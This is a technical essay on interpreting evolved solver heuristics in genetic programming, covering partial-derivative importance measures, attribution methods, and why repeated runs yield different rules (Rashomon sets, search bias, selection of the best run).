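The size of a slope depends on the units of the input. The lot-sizing rule from the cut-selection study is −N_nonz / (dcd × eff). For the earlier cut A, with N_nonz = 4, dcd = 0.5 and eff = 0.4, the slopes are −5 in N_nonz, 40 in dcd and 50 in eff. The slope in eff is ten times as steep as the slope in N_nonz, but efficacy doesn't necessarily matter ten times as much as the number of variables, because one more variable is a small change to a cut, while one more unit of efficacy is more than twice what cut A has.

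Foppa and Scheffler (2026), in *Rethinking catalysis*, correct for this by multiplying each slope by the standard deviation of its input. They call the result a scaled partial effect. It estimates how much the formula's value changes when the input changes by a typical amount, so all the effects are in the units of the output. Suppose the standard deviations among the candidate cuts are 10 for N_nonz and 0.1 for each distance (invented but plausible values). The scaled effects are then −50, 4 and 5, so the number of variables now matters most.

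Foppa and Scheffler applied the measure to a formula for how selectively palladium-alloy catalysts produce ethylene, fitted to 539 measurements. Its eight inputs include times, lengths and energies, so their raw slopes are not comparable. After scaling, the average absolute effects ranged from 0.092 to 2.81. The d-band centre, a measure of the metal surface's electronic structure, had the largest effect.

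For a scoring rule, the relevant standard deviation is the one across the options that compete in a single decision. For the number of constraints, m, this is zero, however much m varies between problems.

### What a ranking determines

A strictly increasing function g changes the scores without changing the ranking. The chain rule gives its effect on the slopes:

∂g(s)/∂x = g′(s) × ∂s/∂x

Here g′(s) is the slope of g at the current score. It is the same for every input, and it is positive except possibly at isolated points where it is zero. So g multiplies all the slopes at a point by one positive number, which keeps their signs and ratios the same but can change their sizes to almost anything. For example, the formulas dcd and exp(dcd × m) rank cuts identically, but with m = 100 and dcd = 0.5, the slope in dcd is 1 for the first and about 5 × 10²³ for the second.

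The ratio of two slopes gives the rate of exchange between those inputs. For cut A, the slopes in N_nonz and eff are −5 and 50, so an extra 0.1 of efficacy makes up for one more variable. A cut with five variables, efficacy 0.5 and the same directed distance scores −20, the same score as cut A. Any other formula that gives the same ranking must have the same rate of exchange.

Averages over many situations are less reliable. Compare x² + 3y with its logarithm, which ranks options identically wherever x² + 3y is positive.

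| Situation | Slopes of x² + 3y in x and y | Slopes of ln(x² + 3y) in x and y |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| x = 5, y = 0 | 10 and 3 | 0.4 and 0.12 |
| Average | 6 and 3 | 1.2 and 1.56 |

On average, x seems more influential in the first formula and y in the second, although the two rules are equivalent. Turning the slopes at each point into shares before averaging removes this discrepancy. With either formula, the share of x is 2/5 at the first point and 10/13 at the second, so its average share is about 58%. If the inputs have different units, the slopes should be scaled first.

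Inputs with the same value for every option are an exception, because a ranking does not even determine the signs of their slopes. In (d − √eff) / nvi, the slope in depth (d) is 1/nvi, which is 2 when nvi = 0.5. Subtracting 100 × d from the formula would change that slope to −98 without changing any ranking, since all cuts in a round have the same depth. Depth can still affect the ranking by changing the slopes in other inputs.

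All this applies only to the order of the options. The cut-selection program also uses the gaps between scores to set how many cuts to add, so the sizes of the slopes matter there too.

### A slope that changes sign

In the rule (d − √eff) / nvi, which Maudet and colleagues evolved for the generalised independent set problem, the slopes in the two inputs that differ between cuts are:

- ∂s/∂eff = −1 / (2 × √eff × nvi)
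- ∂s/∂nvi = (√eff − d) / nvi²

For a cut with eff = 0.25 and nvi = 0.5, they have the following values.

| Depth d | Score | Slope in eff | Slope in nvi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The slope in eff is negative at both depths, and its formula shows that it is negative for every cut the relaxed solution violates. The slope in nvi is positive at the root and negative one level down. It changes sign where √eff equals d, so at the root it is positive for every violated cut. At depth 1, it is negative if the efficacy is below 1, and at depth 2 if the efficacy is below 4.

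In an appendix, Maudet and colleagues sort the inputs of their evolved rules by whether increasing them tends to increase or decrease the score. Neither label fits nvi in this rule, because the direction of its effect depends on where the solver is in the tree. A person designing the rule by hand might have considered this its main feature.

Averages also hide the change in sign. If the two rows of the table were the whole dataset, the average slope in nvi would be zero, while the average absolute slope would be 2. The global Partial Effect that Aldeia and de França define would also be zero if the representative values were averages, because the depth would be 0.5, halfway between the two rows, where √eff − d, and therefore the slope, is zero. An input with a clear influence in both rows would appear to have none. It is safer to calculate the slopes at real data points and average them afterwards,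 as Foppa and Scheffler do. They too found inputs whose effect was positive for some catalysts and negative for others.

### When the other inputs cannot stay fixed

A partial derivative assumes that one input changes while the others stay fixed, which is an odd assumption for efficacy and normalised violation. Both have the cut's violation v as their numerator, with eff = v / ‖α‖ and nvi = v / abs(β), so a larger violation raises both unless the coefficients or the right-hand side also change. Suppose cuts P and Q each have 16 variables, all with coefficient 1, and a right-hand side of 2, so ‖α‖ = 4. If the variables in the relaxed solution add up to 3 in P and 6 in Q, the violations are 1 and 4. Efficacy is then 0.25 for P and 1 for Q, and normalised violation is 0.5 for P and 2 for Q.

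| Cut | v | eff | nvi | Score at depth 0 | Score at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

At the root, the rule prefers Q, the cut with four times the efficacy, even though its slope in efficacy is negative. Substituting the definitions into the rule at depth 0 explains why:

s = −√eff / nvi = −abs(β) / √(‖α‖ × v)

As v grows, the fraction shrinks and the score rises towards zero, because the positive effect of nvi outweighs the negative direct effect of efficacy. When cuts at the root differ only in violation, the rule therefore prefers deeper cuts, although the slope in eff alone would suggest that it prefers shallow ones.

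At other depths, the same substitution gives the slope in v as abs(β) × (√eff / 2 − d) / v². A larger violation raises the score only if √eff is more than twice the depth, which at depth 1 means an efficacy above 4. Below the root, the rule therefore generally gives higher scores to cuts that the relaxed solution barely violates.

A preference for weak cuts may make sense for this class of problems, even though a cut is supposed to remove the relaxed solution decisively. On the harder test problems, SCIP took an average of 71 seconds with no cuts, 306 with the evolved rule and 334 with its default. If cuts mostly slow the solver down here, the weakest ones could be the best choice. Maudet and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the preference could also be an accident of the run.

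The slope in eff is still correct, but it measures the effect of raising efficacy while nvi stays fixed. Efficacy equals nvi times the distance from the cut's boundary to the origin, which is abs(β) / ‖α‖. Raising efficacy alone therefore means comparing the cut with another that is proportionally further from the origin, a comparison few readers would have in mind.

In branch and bound, the best estimate BE is the lower bound z plus the estimated increase in the objective from making the fractional variables integers. The partial derivative of the rule BE + z with respect to z is 1 if BE stays fixed. If the estimated increase stays fixed instead, raising z by 1 also raises BE by 1, so the score rises by 2.

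Dependence between inputs also undermines the main theoretical argument for using slopes as a measure of importance. Kucherenko and Iooss connect them with the total Sobol index, the share of a formula's variance that involves a given input, alone or in combination with others. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this index is at most

(mean squared slope) / (π² × variance of the output)

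An input with very small slopes everywhere therefore cannot be important, but an input with large slopes is not necessarily important. In a test function with eight inputs, the most important input had an index of 0.79 and a bound of 3.83, which is useless because the index cannot exceed 1. The four least important had an index of about 0.0001 and a bound of about 0.0005, low enough to rule them out. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) points out that the bound requires independent inputs, because it relies on splitting the variance between them. Efficacy and normalised violation are not independent.

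For cut-selection rules, one solution is to rewrite the score in terms of v, ‖α‖ and abs(β) before differentiating. Another is to compare pairs of cuts that competed in the same round.

### Other ways to measure importance

Several other methods assign an importance to each input, and their results often differ because they measure different things. Cuts P and Q at the root illustrate the differences. Q scores 0.5 more than P.

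| Method | Question | eff | nvi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Effect at P | How fast does the score change near P? | −2 | +2 |
| Morris elementary effect | How much does the score change per unit if one input alone moves from P's value to Q's? | −1.33 | +0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | How much does each input contribute to the difference between P and Q, along a straight path? | −0.5 | +1 |
| SHAP | How much does each input contribute to that difference, averaged over every order of changing the inputs? | −0.625 | +1.125 |

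A Morris elementary effect is a slope measured over a sizeable step. The full method repeats the step from many starting points and averages the results. Kucherenko and Iooss explain that a large spread in these results suggests that the input interacts with others or has a curved effect. They consider the partial derivative more accurate, because a large step can miss effects narrower than the step. But a large step can also find effects that the derivative misses, as the max(PT, D) example showed.

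Integrated Gradients averages the slope in each input along the straight line from a reference point, which the user must choose, to the point of interest. It then multiplies each average by that input's total change. The resulting contributions sum to the difference in score between the two points, here −0.5 + 1 = 0.5.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is based on a method for dividing the winnings of a team game among the players. If efficacy changes from P's value to Q's before nvi changes, the score falls by 1. If it changes after nvi, the score falls by 0.25. SHAP averages the two, so efficacy's contribution is −0.625. This example uses P as the reference to keep the arithmetic short, but SHAP normally explains the difference from the average prediction. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so practical versions use approximations. The global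 version of SHAP averages the absolute contributions over the data.

Permutation importance has no row in the table because it needs a measure of performance. It measures how much worse the predictions become when the values of one input are shuffled across the data. For a cut-selection rule, one could shuffle efficacy among the candidate cuts and measure the solving time. Of the methods here, this comes closest to measuring whether an input is useful. Slopes alone can't show that, because a rule may respond strongly to an input that does nothing to speed up the solver.

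Shuffling dependent inputs can produce impossible options, such as a cut with more integer variables than variables in total. *Sensitivity Analysis Based Feature-Guided Evolution for Symbolic Regression* (de Vries, 2018) built shuffling into GP. The program used it to measure the importance of pieces of formulas and put important pieces back into the population. The resulting models were not significantly better than those from standard GP.

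### A test on 100 physics equations

To test whether such explanations are correct, Aldeia and de França used the Feynman benchmark, whose data come from 100 known equations in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum physics. For each equation, they took 1,000 training and 30 test observations, all without noise.

They fitted ten kinds of model to every dataset:

- two symbolic regression programs, ITEA and Operon, both of which evolve formulas
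- linear regression, Lasso regression (a linear model that can drop inputs) and a single decision tree
- a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network, a support vector machine and k-nearest neighbours

They tuned the settings of every method except linear regression by cross-validation on the training data. They ran each method that involves randomness 30 times on each dataset.

They then applied the five explanation methods already described and three others, SAGE, LIME and ELA. SAGE divides a model's predictive power among its inputs, as SHAP divides a prediction. LIME and ELA both fit a simple linear model around one observation, but LIME fits it to artificial points and ELA to the nearest real ones. A ninth method assigned importance at random, as a baseline. They applied Partial Effects only to the linear models and the two symbolic regression programs, for which derivatives were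 available.

Of the five measures used to assess the explanations, the first three apply only to local explanations and test their robustness. The other two compare an explanation of the fitted model with the same method's explanation of the true equation.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Stability | how much the explanation changes for points very close by |
| Infidelity | the squared error when the explanation predicts how the output changes |
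| Jaccard stability | whether the most important input stays the same for points very close by |
| Cosine similarity | whether the two sets of importances point in the same direction, from −1 to 1 |
| Normalised squared error | how far apart the two sets of importances are, including their sizes |

ITEA and Operon gave the most accurate predictions. The linear models and the single decision tree were the least accurate. For local explanations, Partial Effects, SHAP and ELA were the best at identifying the same input as most important for nearby points, whichever model they explained. But ELA had worse infidelity than random importance. Integrated Gradients was unstable with forests, boosted trees and k-nearest neighbours, whose predictions change in steps. Explanations of the evolved formulas were almost as robust as those of the true equations.

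The direction of the local importances was nearly always right, with cosine similarities close to 1 for almost every combination of model and method. The two symbolic regression programs had the best results with every explanation method except LIME. For the black-box models, SHAP's errors were comparatively small. Partial Effects were much faster than SHAP. A global explanation of an ITEA formula typically took 0.14 seconds, compared with about 25 for SHAP, and one of an Operon formula took 0.66 seconds, compared with about 12.

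The global cosine similarities were also very high, but they are weaker evidence than the local results. With Partial Effects, the median was 1.0 for ITEA and 0.98 for Operon, and with SHAP it was 1.0 for both, but random importance scored 0.85 for both programs. Global Partial Effects and SHAP values are averages of absolute values, so they cannot point in opposite directions, and even a poor explanation gets a high similarity.

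To count exact recoveries, Aldeia and de França subtracted the true equation from the evolved formula and checked whether the difference simplified to zero. At least one of the two programs recovered about 42% of the equations, and both recovered only 7%. ITEA recovered more than Operon, partly because its restricted form can express nearly half of the benchmark. Neither program recovered the remaining 58% or so, but the explanations were still close to the truth because a formula can have nearly the same slopes as the true equation without looking like it.

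Accurate slopes depend on a good fit. Aldeia and de França also tried four harder problems from the GP literature. One of them, Korns-11, is 6.87 + 11 × cos(7.23 × x³), with four extra inputs that have no effect. Neither ITEA nor Operon came close to recovering this equation. A typical ITEA formula was a sum of nine cosine terms that used all five inputs. With Partial Effects, the cosine similarity to the true importances was −0.07 for ITEA and 0.05 for Operon, so the slopes were essentially unrelated to the real equation.

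Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate slopes. On Pagie-1, another of the hard problems, Operon's typical error was only 0.01, but the cosine similarity of its Partial Effects was 0.85. This can happen with any formula, because adding a term such as 0.001 × sin(1000x) changes the formula's value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1.

The slopes of an evolved heuristic describe that rule exactly, wherever they exist, but there are no correct slopes to check them against. The benchmark data came from a physics equation, which gives a correct slope for every input at every point, whereas nobody has a true formula for the score a cut deserves. Two rules for choosing cuts might have opposite slopes and work equally well.

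Some of the measures still apply. Stability can reveal slopes that change abruptly between similar cuts. Local cosine similarity works well for comparing two rules because, like the signs and ratios of the slopes, it stays the same when all the slopes at a point are multiplied by the same positive number. Normalised squared error would penalise differences in the size of the slopes that don't affect any ranking.

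A closer test for heuristics would be to evolve rules that imitate the rankings of a known handwritten rule, then compare their partial derivatives with those of the original. This could show whether the derivatives reveal a known preference in an unfamiliar formula. Testing whether that preference makes the solver fast would still require changing the rule and timing the solver again.

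## Why repeated runs return different rules

A partial derivative describes one rule, and a second run of the same search will usually return a different rule with different slopes. The runs diverge because chance enters at many points:

- The program builds the first population at random.
- It draws the formulas for each tournament at random. If the best ones tie, the program used by Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, also picks the winner at random.
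- It decides by chance whether to cross two parents, with probability 0.9 in both solver studies, and where to cut each tree.
- It mutates a formula with a small probability, 0.1 in the solver studies. The position and the new branch are both random.
- Some systems draw their training problems at random, once per run or afresh in each generation.
- If fitness is a solving time, the same rule gets a slightly different fitness each time, because a computer rarely takes exactly as long twice.

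The effects of these choices build up over generations. Suppose two formulas would average 3.50 and 3.51 seconds over many timings, but a busy processor adds 0.02 seconds to the faster one's measured time. If they meet in a tournament, the slower one wins and becomes a parent, and the offspring the faster one would have had are never created. By the last generation, the population may have little in common with the one that would otherwise have evolved.

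Timing in the cut-selection study may be noisy. Maudet and colleagues solved the test problems one at a time but ran the training in parallel on machines with 128 cores, where programs compete for memory. The training times, which decide the tournaments, are therefore probably noisier than the test times. The study also attributes much of the variation between runs to the quality of the first population, but it did not test this separately. Doing so would require runs that start from the same population and differ only afterwards.

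Some of the disagreement between runs also seems to come from fitting particular training problems. Xu and Neumann (2025), in *Quality Diversity Genetic Programming for Learning Scheduling Heuristics*, evolved rules for a simulated factory, using either the same training problems throughout a run or new ones in each generation. With ordinary GP, new problems gave a smaller spread of test results in all six factory settings. In one setting, the average lateness was 205.2 with a standard deviation of 5.3 for fixed problems, and 198.0 with a standard deviation of 2.4 for changing ones.

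### Four kinds of difference

Two runs that return different formulas can differ in any of these ways.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the spelling | z and z + z rank every set of nodes identically |
| The decisions, but not the performance | two rules choose different jobs, and the jobs finish equally late on average |
| The performance | one run gets stuck with a slower rule |
| The training data | each run learned from its own sample of problems |

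Differences in how rules are written don't matter when comparing the decisions they make. If two rules perform differently, at least one run missed a better rule, which a longer search might have found. If the training data differ, as they did between the MIPLIB seeds of GP2S, the runs were solving different tasks, so there is less reason to expect their rules to agree. The hard case is two rules that make different decisions but perform equally well, because performance then gives no reason to prefer one interpretation of the problem over the other.

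*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) describes some very long runs that show formulas differing only in how they are written. The task was a Boolean function with six inputs, two of which select which of the other four becomes the output. Fitness counted how many of the 64 possible input combinations a formula got right, so any two formulas that score 64 behave identically.

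In Langdon's runs, the trees grew to hundreds of thousands of nodes, but typically only a few hundred nodes around the root affected the output. Within one population of 500, this working part became nearly the same in every tree and hardly changed over the next hundred generations. Its details differed between runs, so a whole population settling on one formula doesn't show that the problem has only one good formula. The runs also differed in performance, as one got stuck at 62 correct cases.

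### Fifteen runs on the same problems

In the cut-selection study, Maudet and colleagues report that the fifteen runs for a problem class did not converge to identical formulas. All fifteen used the same 50 training problems, so the training data cannot explain why the formulas differ. The study also reports the average training time of the fifteen rules, in seconds, and its standard deviation across runs. The last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the average.

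| Problem class | Mean training time | Standard deviation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow | 3.53 | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Maximum satisfiability | 4.25 | 0.06 | 1.4% |
| Generalised independent set | 2.53 | 0.02 | 0.8% |
| Mixed-integer knapsack | 16.65 | 0.48 | 2.9% |
| Cutting stock | 7.12 | 1.40 | 19.7% |
| Bin packing | 6.83 | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| Capacitated lot-sizing | 4.19 | 0.02 | 0.5% |

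For the first three classes, which are synthetic, the paper's text gives a standard deviation below 0.06 seconds, but its table lists 0.10 for network flow. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since 0.10 seconds is still less than 3% of the average.

For every class except cutting stock, different formulas took nearly the same time. The spread is also small compared with the improvement during evolution. In the winning runs for the synthetic classes, bin packing and lot-sizing, the best training time fell by 0.2 to 0.7 seconds over the 20 generations. On cutting stock, the runs differed so much that some probably found clearly better rules than others.

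The paper prints only the seven winning formulas out of 105. Without the other 98, nobody can tell whether the fifteen runs for a class produced the same behaviour written in different ways or fifteen different behaviours. The answer greatly affects how to interpret the printed rule.

### Why the formula is one draw from many

The usual explanation for the disagreement has four premises:

1. The space of formulas is vast, and a run tests very few of them.
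2. Many formulas share the same behaviour.
3. Many behaviours perform almost equally well.
4. The search reaches some forms much more easily than others.

If all four are true, the formula a run returns is one draw from many acceptable formulas, some of which are much more likely to come up than others.

The first premise is simple arithmetic. With β inputs and α two-argument operators, the number of full trees with r levels of operators is

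β^(2^r) × α^(2^r − 1)

because such a tree has 2^r leaves and 2^r − 1 branching points. With r = 3, this gives the roughly 100 billion trees already mentioned for the node-selection study by Maudet and Danoy (7⁸ × 4⁷). The cut-selection study has ten inputs, counting the large constant M, so the same formula gives 10⁸ × 4⁷, or about 1.6 × 10¹², even without the exponential and the square root. A run there tests at most 64 × 20 = 1,280 formulas, which is fewer than one in a billion. Larger trees are also allowed, so the true share is smaller still.

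A large search space does not by itself make runs disagree. A bowl-shaped curve has infinitely many points, but a search that always moves downhill reaches the same lowest point from any start. The other premises are needed to explain why GP runs disagree.

### Many formulas with one behaviour

*Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of redundancy. The formulas x⁴ + x³ and x² × (x² + x) are the same function, but if squaring counts as one operator, the first needs five operators and the second only four.

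Kronberger and colleagues measured how often different trees represent the same formula by listing every possible tree for formulas with one variable and adjustable constants. They used equality saturation to find equivalent trees and counted two formulas as the same if they differed only in how their constants were arranged. With at most ten nodes, there were about 50 trees for each of the 80,407 distinct expressions. This ratio grows exponentially with the length limit.

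For scoring rules, redundancy could be greater or smaller. The evolved rules for cuts and nodes have no adjustable constants apart from M, which removes one source of duplicates. But different functions can rank options identically, as s and exp(s) do, which adds another source.

A run therefore tests fewer distinct ideas than formulas. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) cites a study in which only around 40% of the expressions visited by a simple GP system were unique. Researchers still disagree about whether this repetition is wasteful. When many formulas share a good behaviour, a run has more chances of finding one of them, and changes that don't affect behaviour may lead the search to formulas that can be improved.

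If this were the whole explanation, the rules from every run might still make the same decisions. It leaves open how many different behaviours are nearly as good as the best.

### Different decisions, nearly equal performance

Xu and Neumann looked for such behaviours directly. Their factory has ten machines and needs a sequencing rule, which chooses the next job for a machine, and a routing rule, which chooses a machine for a job. To describe a pair of rules, they recorded its choices in four sequencing and four routing situations, each with three options. Like Hildebrandt and Branke, they coded each choice by its place in a reference rule's ranking, here 0, 1 or 2.

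Each rule makes four choices, each among three options, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible behaviours per rule, so a map of rule pairs has 81 × 81 = 6,561 cells. An ordinary GP run searches only for the best rule overall. Xu and Neumann's quality-diversity search keeps the best pair found in each cell and selects parents from the whole map.

On the map from one of these searches, several routing behaviours came close to the best score when combined with a suitable sequencing behaviour. Three searches that began with the same first population also ended with different winners. All three winners had sequencing behaviour 0, meaning they agreed with the reference rule's first choice in all four sequencing situations, but they differed in routing. The table shows each routing code in base 3, which gives its four choices. Lower scores are better.

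| Search | Best training score | Routing code | Routing choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GP | 0.633 | 7 | 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| Quality-diversity | 0.604 | 27 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Quality-diversity, with half the parent selections random | 0.605 | 19 | 0, 2, 0, 1 |

(Xu and Neumann describe 0.633 as the highest performance, but the factory is trying to minimise these scores, so it is the worst of the three.)

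The two quality-diversity searches have nearly equal scores, but their rules agree in only one of the four routing situations. This is the clearest available example of different decisions leading to equal performance, though it is only one example. The three searches used different methods, so they were not strictly repeated runs, and the scores come from training problems. The map is also coarse, so there are more behaviours than it can show.

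### The Rashomon set

Machine-learning researchers call a collection of nearly equivalent models a Rashomon set, after a 1950 film about conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name to data analysis. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the set as

R(F, f\*, ε) = { f in F : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f\*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models being considered, Loss measures how badly a model does on the training data, f\* is a reference model (usually the best one known), and ε is the margin. For an evolved heuristic, F contains all the formulas that the inputs and operators allow, and Loss can be the average solving time. Rudin and colleagues recommend a margin small enough that the extra loss makes little or no practical difference.

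Maudet and Danoy's network-flow results give a small example. The table shows solving times in seconds for five ways of choosing the next node.

| Rule | Problems of training size | Larger problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, depth-first | 2.9 | 17.4 |
| Evolved rule, BE / d | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| Best estimate first | 3.0 | 18.6 |
| Lowest bound first | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| SCIP's default | 3.3 | 20.0 |

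If the loss is the time in the middle column and ε is 0.1 seconds, the Rashomon set contains the first four rules but not SCIP's default. If ε is 0.4 seconds, it contains all five. The set therefore depends on the choice of ε, which the data don't determine.

On the larger problems, the four rules that were almost tied are up to 15% apart. This gap may be noise, but it illustrates underspecification, where the training criterion doesn't determine something that matters later. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes a large study of this in neural networks for images, language and medicine. The researchers trained several copies of each model on the same data, usually changing only the random starting values, and checked that the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data. The copies differed much more on "stress tests", such as classifying pixelated images, sometimes ten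 times as much.

In the cut-selection study, the criterion is average solving time, so any preference that hardly affects this average can vary from run to run, including whether an input raises or lowers the score. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) says that two models exhibit multiplicity if they are within a set margin of each other on every chosen performance measure but differ by more than a set threshold on something else of interest. For scoring rules, that something could be the share of decisions on which they disagree, or the sign of a slope.

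A large Rashomon set can also help, because under weak assumptions it must contain a simple model, as Rudin and colleagues explain. If the set includes a neighbourhood of complicated functions, and simple functions can approximate complicated ones well, at least one simple function lies in that neighbourhood. A person who dislikes the formula from one run would therefore have a fair chance of finding a more readable one that works about as well.

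### Forms that are easy to reach

Runs are much more likely to return some acceptable formulas than others. If all were equally likely, two runs would almost never return the same one. Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022) studied this in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, using a system small enough to describe almost completely. Linear GP evolves a list of instructions instead of a tree. In their study, each program had exactly six instructions and computed a true-or-false output from three true-or-false inputs.

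Each program has six instructions, chosen from 200 possibilities, so there are 200⁶ = 6.4 × 10¹³ programs. Three true-or-false inputs have eight combinations, and a program's behaviour is its list of eight outputs, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 possible behaviours. In a random sample of one billion programs, almost 109 million always returned "false", whereas an equal division would have given each behaviour about 4 million. One of the rarer behaviours appeared 772 times, and 17 behaviours never appeared.

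Simple behaviours are common because they leave more room for useless code. If a behaviour needs only two of a program's six instructions, the other four can be almost anything, which allows up to 200⁴ = 1.6 billion variations of the same working code, compared with at most 200 if it needs five. Mutations often change only the useless code, and 73.8% of mutations in the sample left the behaviour unchanged.

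Hu and colleagues then let programs evolve towards chosen targets by single mutations, accepting any change that did not make the program worse. Searches that reached the rarest target usually did so from one of two behaviours, each produced by more than a million programs in the sample. Four other behaviours also differed from the target in only one output, but each was produced by fewer than 3,000 programs, and searches reached the target from them much less often. Many searches for this target didn't reach it within 2,000 steps.

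This system has no crossover and no population, so its numbers don't apply to evolved scheduling or cut-selection rules, but there is some evidence of a similar effect in tree GP. Kronberger and colleagues cite earlier work by Daida and others in which the search visited certain tree shapes much more often than others, and was less successful when the solution had an unlikely shape. Xu and Neumann's maps also suggest a similar effect. In 30 runs with fixed training problems, ordinary GP filled an average of 10.7% of the cells by generation 20 and only 11.4% by generation 200. It found nearly all its behaviours early and then kept returning to them, while the two quality-diversity searches eventually filled 36% and 72%.

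This bias makes runs agree more often than they would under a fair draw, so agreement between runs can also be misleading. If ten runs return rules with the same simple behaviour, that behaviour may be the best for the problem or only the easiest to reach. The tournaments in the two solver studies add another bias, towards smaller trees.

### Fixing the seed

Reusing the same seed and settings removes the disagreement between runs because it repeats the same random choices. This helps when checking a published result. But another seed would give another formula just as reliably, and nothing about the problem makes one seed more suitable than another. Ganesh and colleagues list the seed among a developer's arbitrary choices, whose effect on the final model is known only after training.

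A fixed seed may not make a run repeatable if fitness is a measured time. The seed repeats the random draws for each tournament, but small differences in timing can still change the winner of a close one. After that, the same random numbers apply to different formulas. Measuring fitness by a count that doesn't depend on the machine, such as the number of subproblems explored, could solve this, but it would ignore how long each subproblem takes, which is much of what a cut-selection rule is supposed to control.

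### Searching without chance

A stronger objection is that GP searches unreliably. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out that a random search has an unknown probability of missing any given good function. Perhaps a systematic search would find one best formula and eliminate the differences between runs.

In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) tried this on the relation between the universe's expansion rate and redshift, a measure of how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. They generated every formula with one variable and up to ten nodes from a small set of operators. The 5.2 million valid trees reduced to 134,234 unique functions, which they fitted to 32 measurements of the expansion rate and, separately, to 1,590 supernovae.

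They ranked the functions by description length, the amount of information needed to state a formula, its constants and its remaining errors. The Friedmann equation, which standard cosmology predicts, ranked 39th for the first dataset and 37th for the second when x³ was written as x × x × x. Writing x³ as a power instead moved the equation up to 38th and 34th.

The 150 best functions were almost indistinguishable up to a redshift of about 1, where most of the data lie. Bartlett and colleagues explain why with the best function for the supernovae. Let z be the redshift and x = 1 + z. If matter makes up a third of the universe's energy today, which is close to the measured value, the Friedmann equation gives the square of the expansion rate, relative to today, as (2 + x³) / 3. The rival function is xˣ. Near z = 0, they expand as follows:

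- (2 + x³) / 3 = 1 + z + z² + z³/3
- xˣ = 1 + z + z² + z³/2 + …

They are identical up to the z² term, so they separate only at higher redshifts.

| Redshift z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2 + x³) / 3 | 1 | 1.79 | 3.33 | 9.67 |
| xˣ | 1 | 1.84 | 4 | 27 |

At z = 0.5, the two expansion rates differ by just over 1%, while the direct measurements typically have errors of about 20%, so no search method could tell the formulas apart with such data.

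The near-ties appeared even though chance played no part in which formulas this search considered, so randomness in the search didn't cause the ambiguity here. A GP run would have returned one of the near-tied formulas, and repeated runs could have revealed others. The advantage of an exhaustive search is that it can print the full ranking. If it printed only its top formula, it would return the same one every time and hide the near-ties.

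Runs can also disagree because chance leads some of them to miss the better formulas entirely. Kronberger and colleagues compared GP with a search that tries unique expressions in random order, using short formulas on two real datasets. For the same number of tests, GP was less likely to find the best expressions. The random search had an advantage because it started from a list with duplicates already removed, but the result shows that GP can fail even in a small search space.

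*Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) describes a trade-off between searching an incomplete space completely and searching a rather complete space incompletely, as GP does. A complete search is infeasible for cut selection. Even if only one in a thousand of the 1.6 × 10¹² trees counted earlier were distinct, timing each distinct tree on 50 problems, at 3.5 seconds per problem, would keep 128 cores busy for about 70 years.

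### When one formula is clearly best

The third objection is that runs sometimes agree. On the physics equations in the previous section, at least one of two GP programs recovered about 42% of the laws exactly. This would be nearly impossible if the programs returned arbitrary formulas.

Exact recovery is possible when one formula clearly ranks above the others on the data and the search can reach it. Bartlett and colleagues tested the first condition with artificial measurements generated from the Friedmann equation. With errors of 20%, as in the real data, they needed about 1,000 measurements before the true equation ranked first. With 10% errors, a few hundred were enough, and with errors of 5% or less, ten were enough. So the real data were ambiguous because they had too few measurements and too much noise.

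Kahlmeyer and colleagues replaced evolution with a search that samples small formula structures without favouring any and tries every combination of operators in each. To reach larger formulas, the search also looks for useful pieces, such as x₁ / x₂, and treats each as a new input. On standard benchmarks, this method recovered known formulas more often than the leading alternatives, including those based on GP. Some failures on such benchmarks therefore occur because the search misses the known formula, not because several answers are equally good.

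Two scoring rules can make different decisions and still be equally fast on average. More training problems and more careful timing would separate rules that only appeared to be tied, but not rules that really are. Physical laws don't have this problem, because two different laws predict different measurements somewhere, so enough accurate data will eventually separate them. It is unknown whether true ties between rules are common in cut selection.

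### Keeping the best of fifteen

Maudet and colleagues dealt with the disagreement by keeping the rule with the lowest training time in each class. This is a sensible way to get a good rule, but it makes the chosen rule look better than it is. Training time depends on a rule's quality but also on luck, such as random delays and how well the rule happens to suit those 50 problems, so choosing the lowest of fifteen times favours lucky rules.

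The effect can be large. Suppose all fifteen network-flow rules were equally good, and their training times varied only by luck, following a normal distribution with a mean of 3.53 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.10 seconds. The lowest of the fifteen times would on average be 1.74 standard deviations below the mean, or about 3.36 seconds. That rule would appear to be 5% faster than the average rule without being any better.

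In reality, some of the spread probably reflects real differences. The share of the winner's lead that should remain on new problems is then roughly

variance from real differences / (variance from real differences + variance from luck)

If the two variances are equal, about half of the lead is real. The same selection happens within every run, which returns the fastest of up to 1,280 formulas on the same 50 problems. Ganesh and colleagues warn that choosing among many trained models in this way can cause overfitting.

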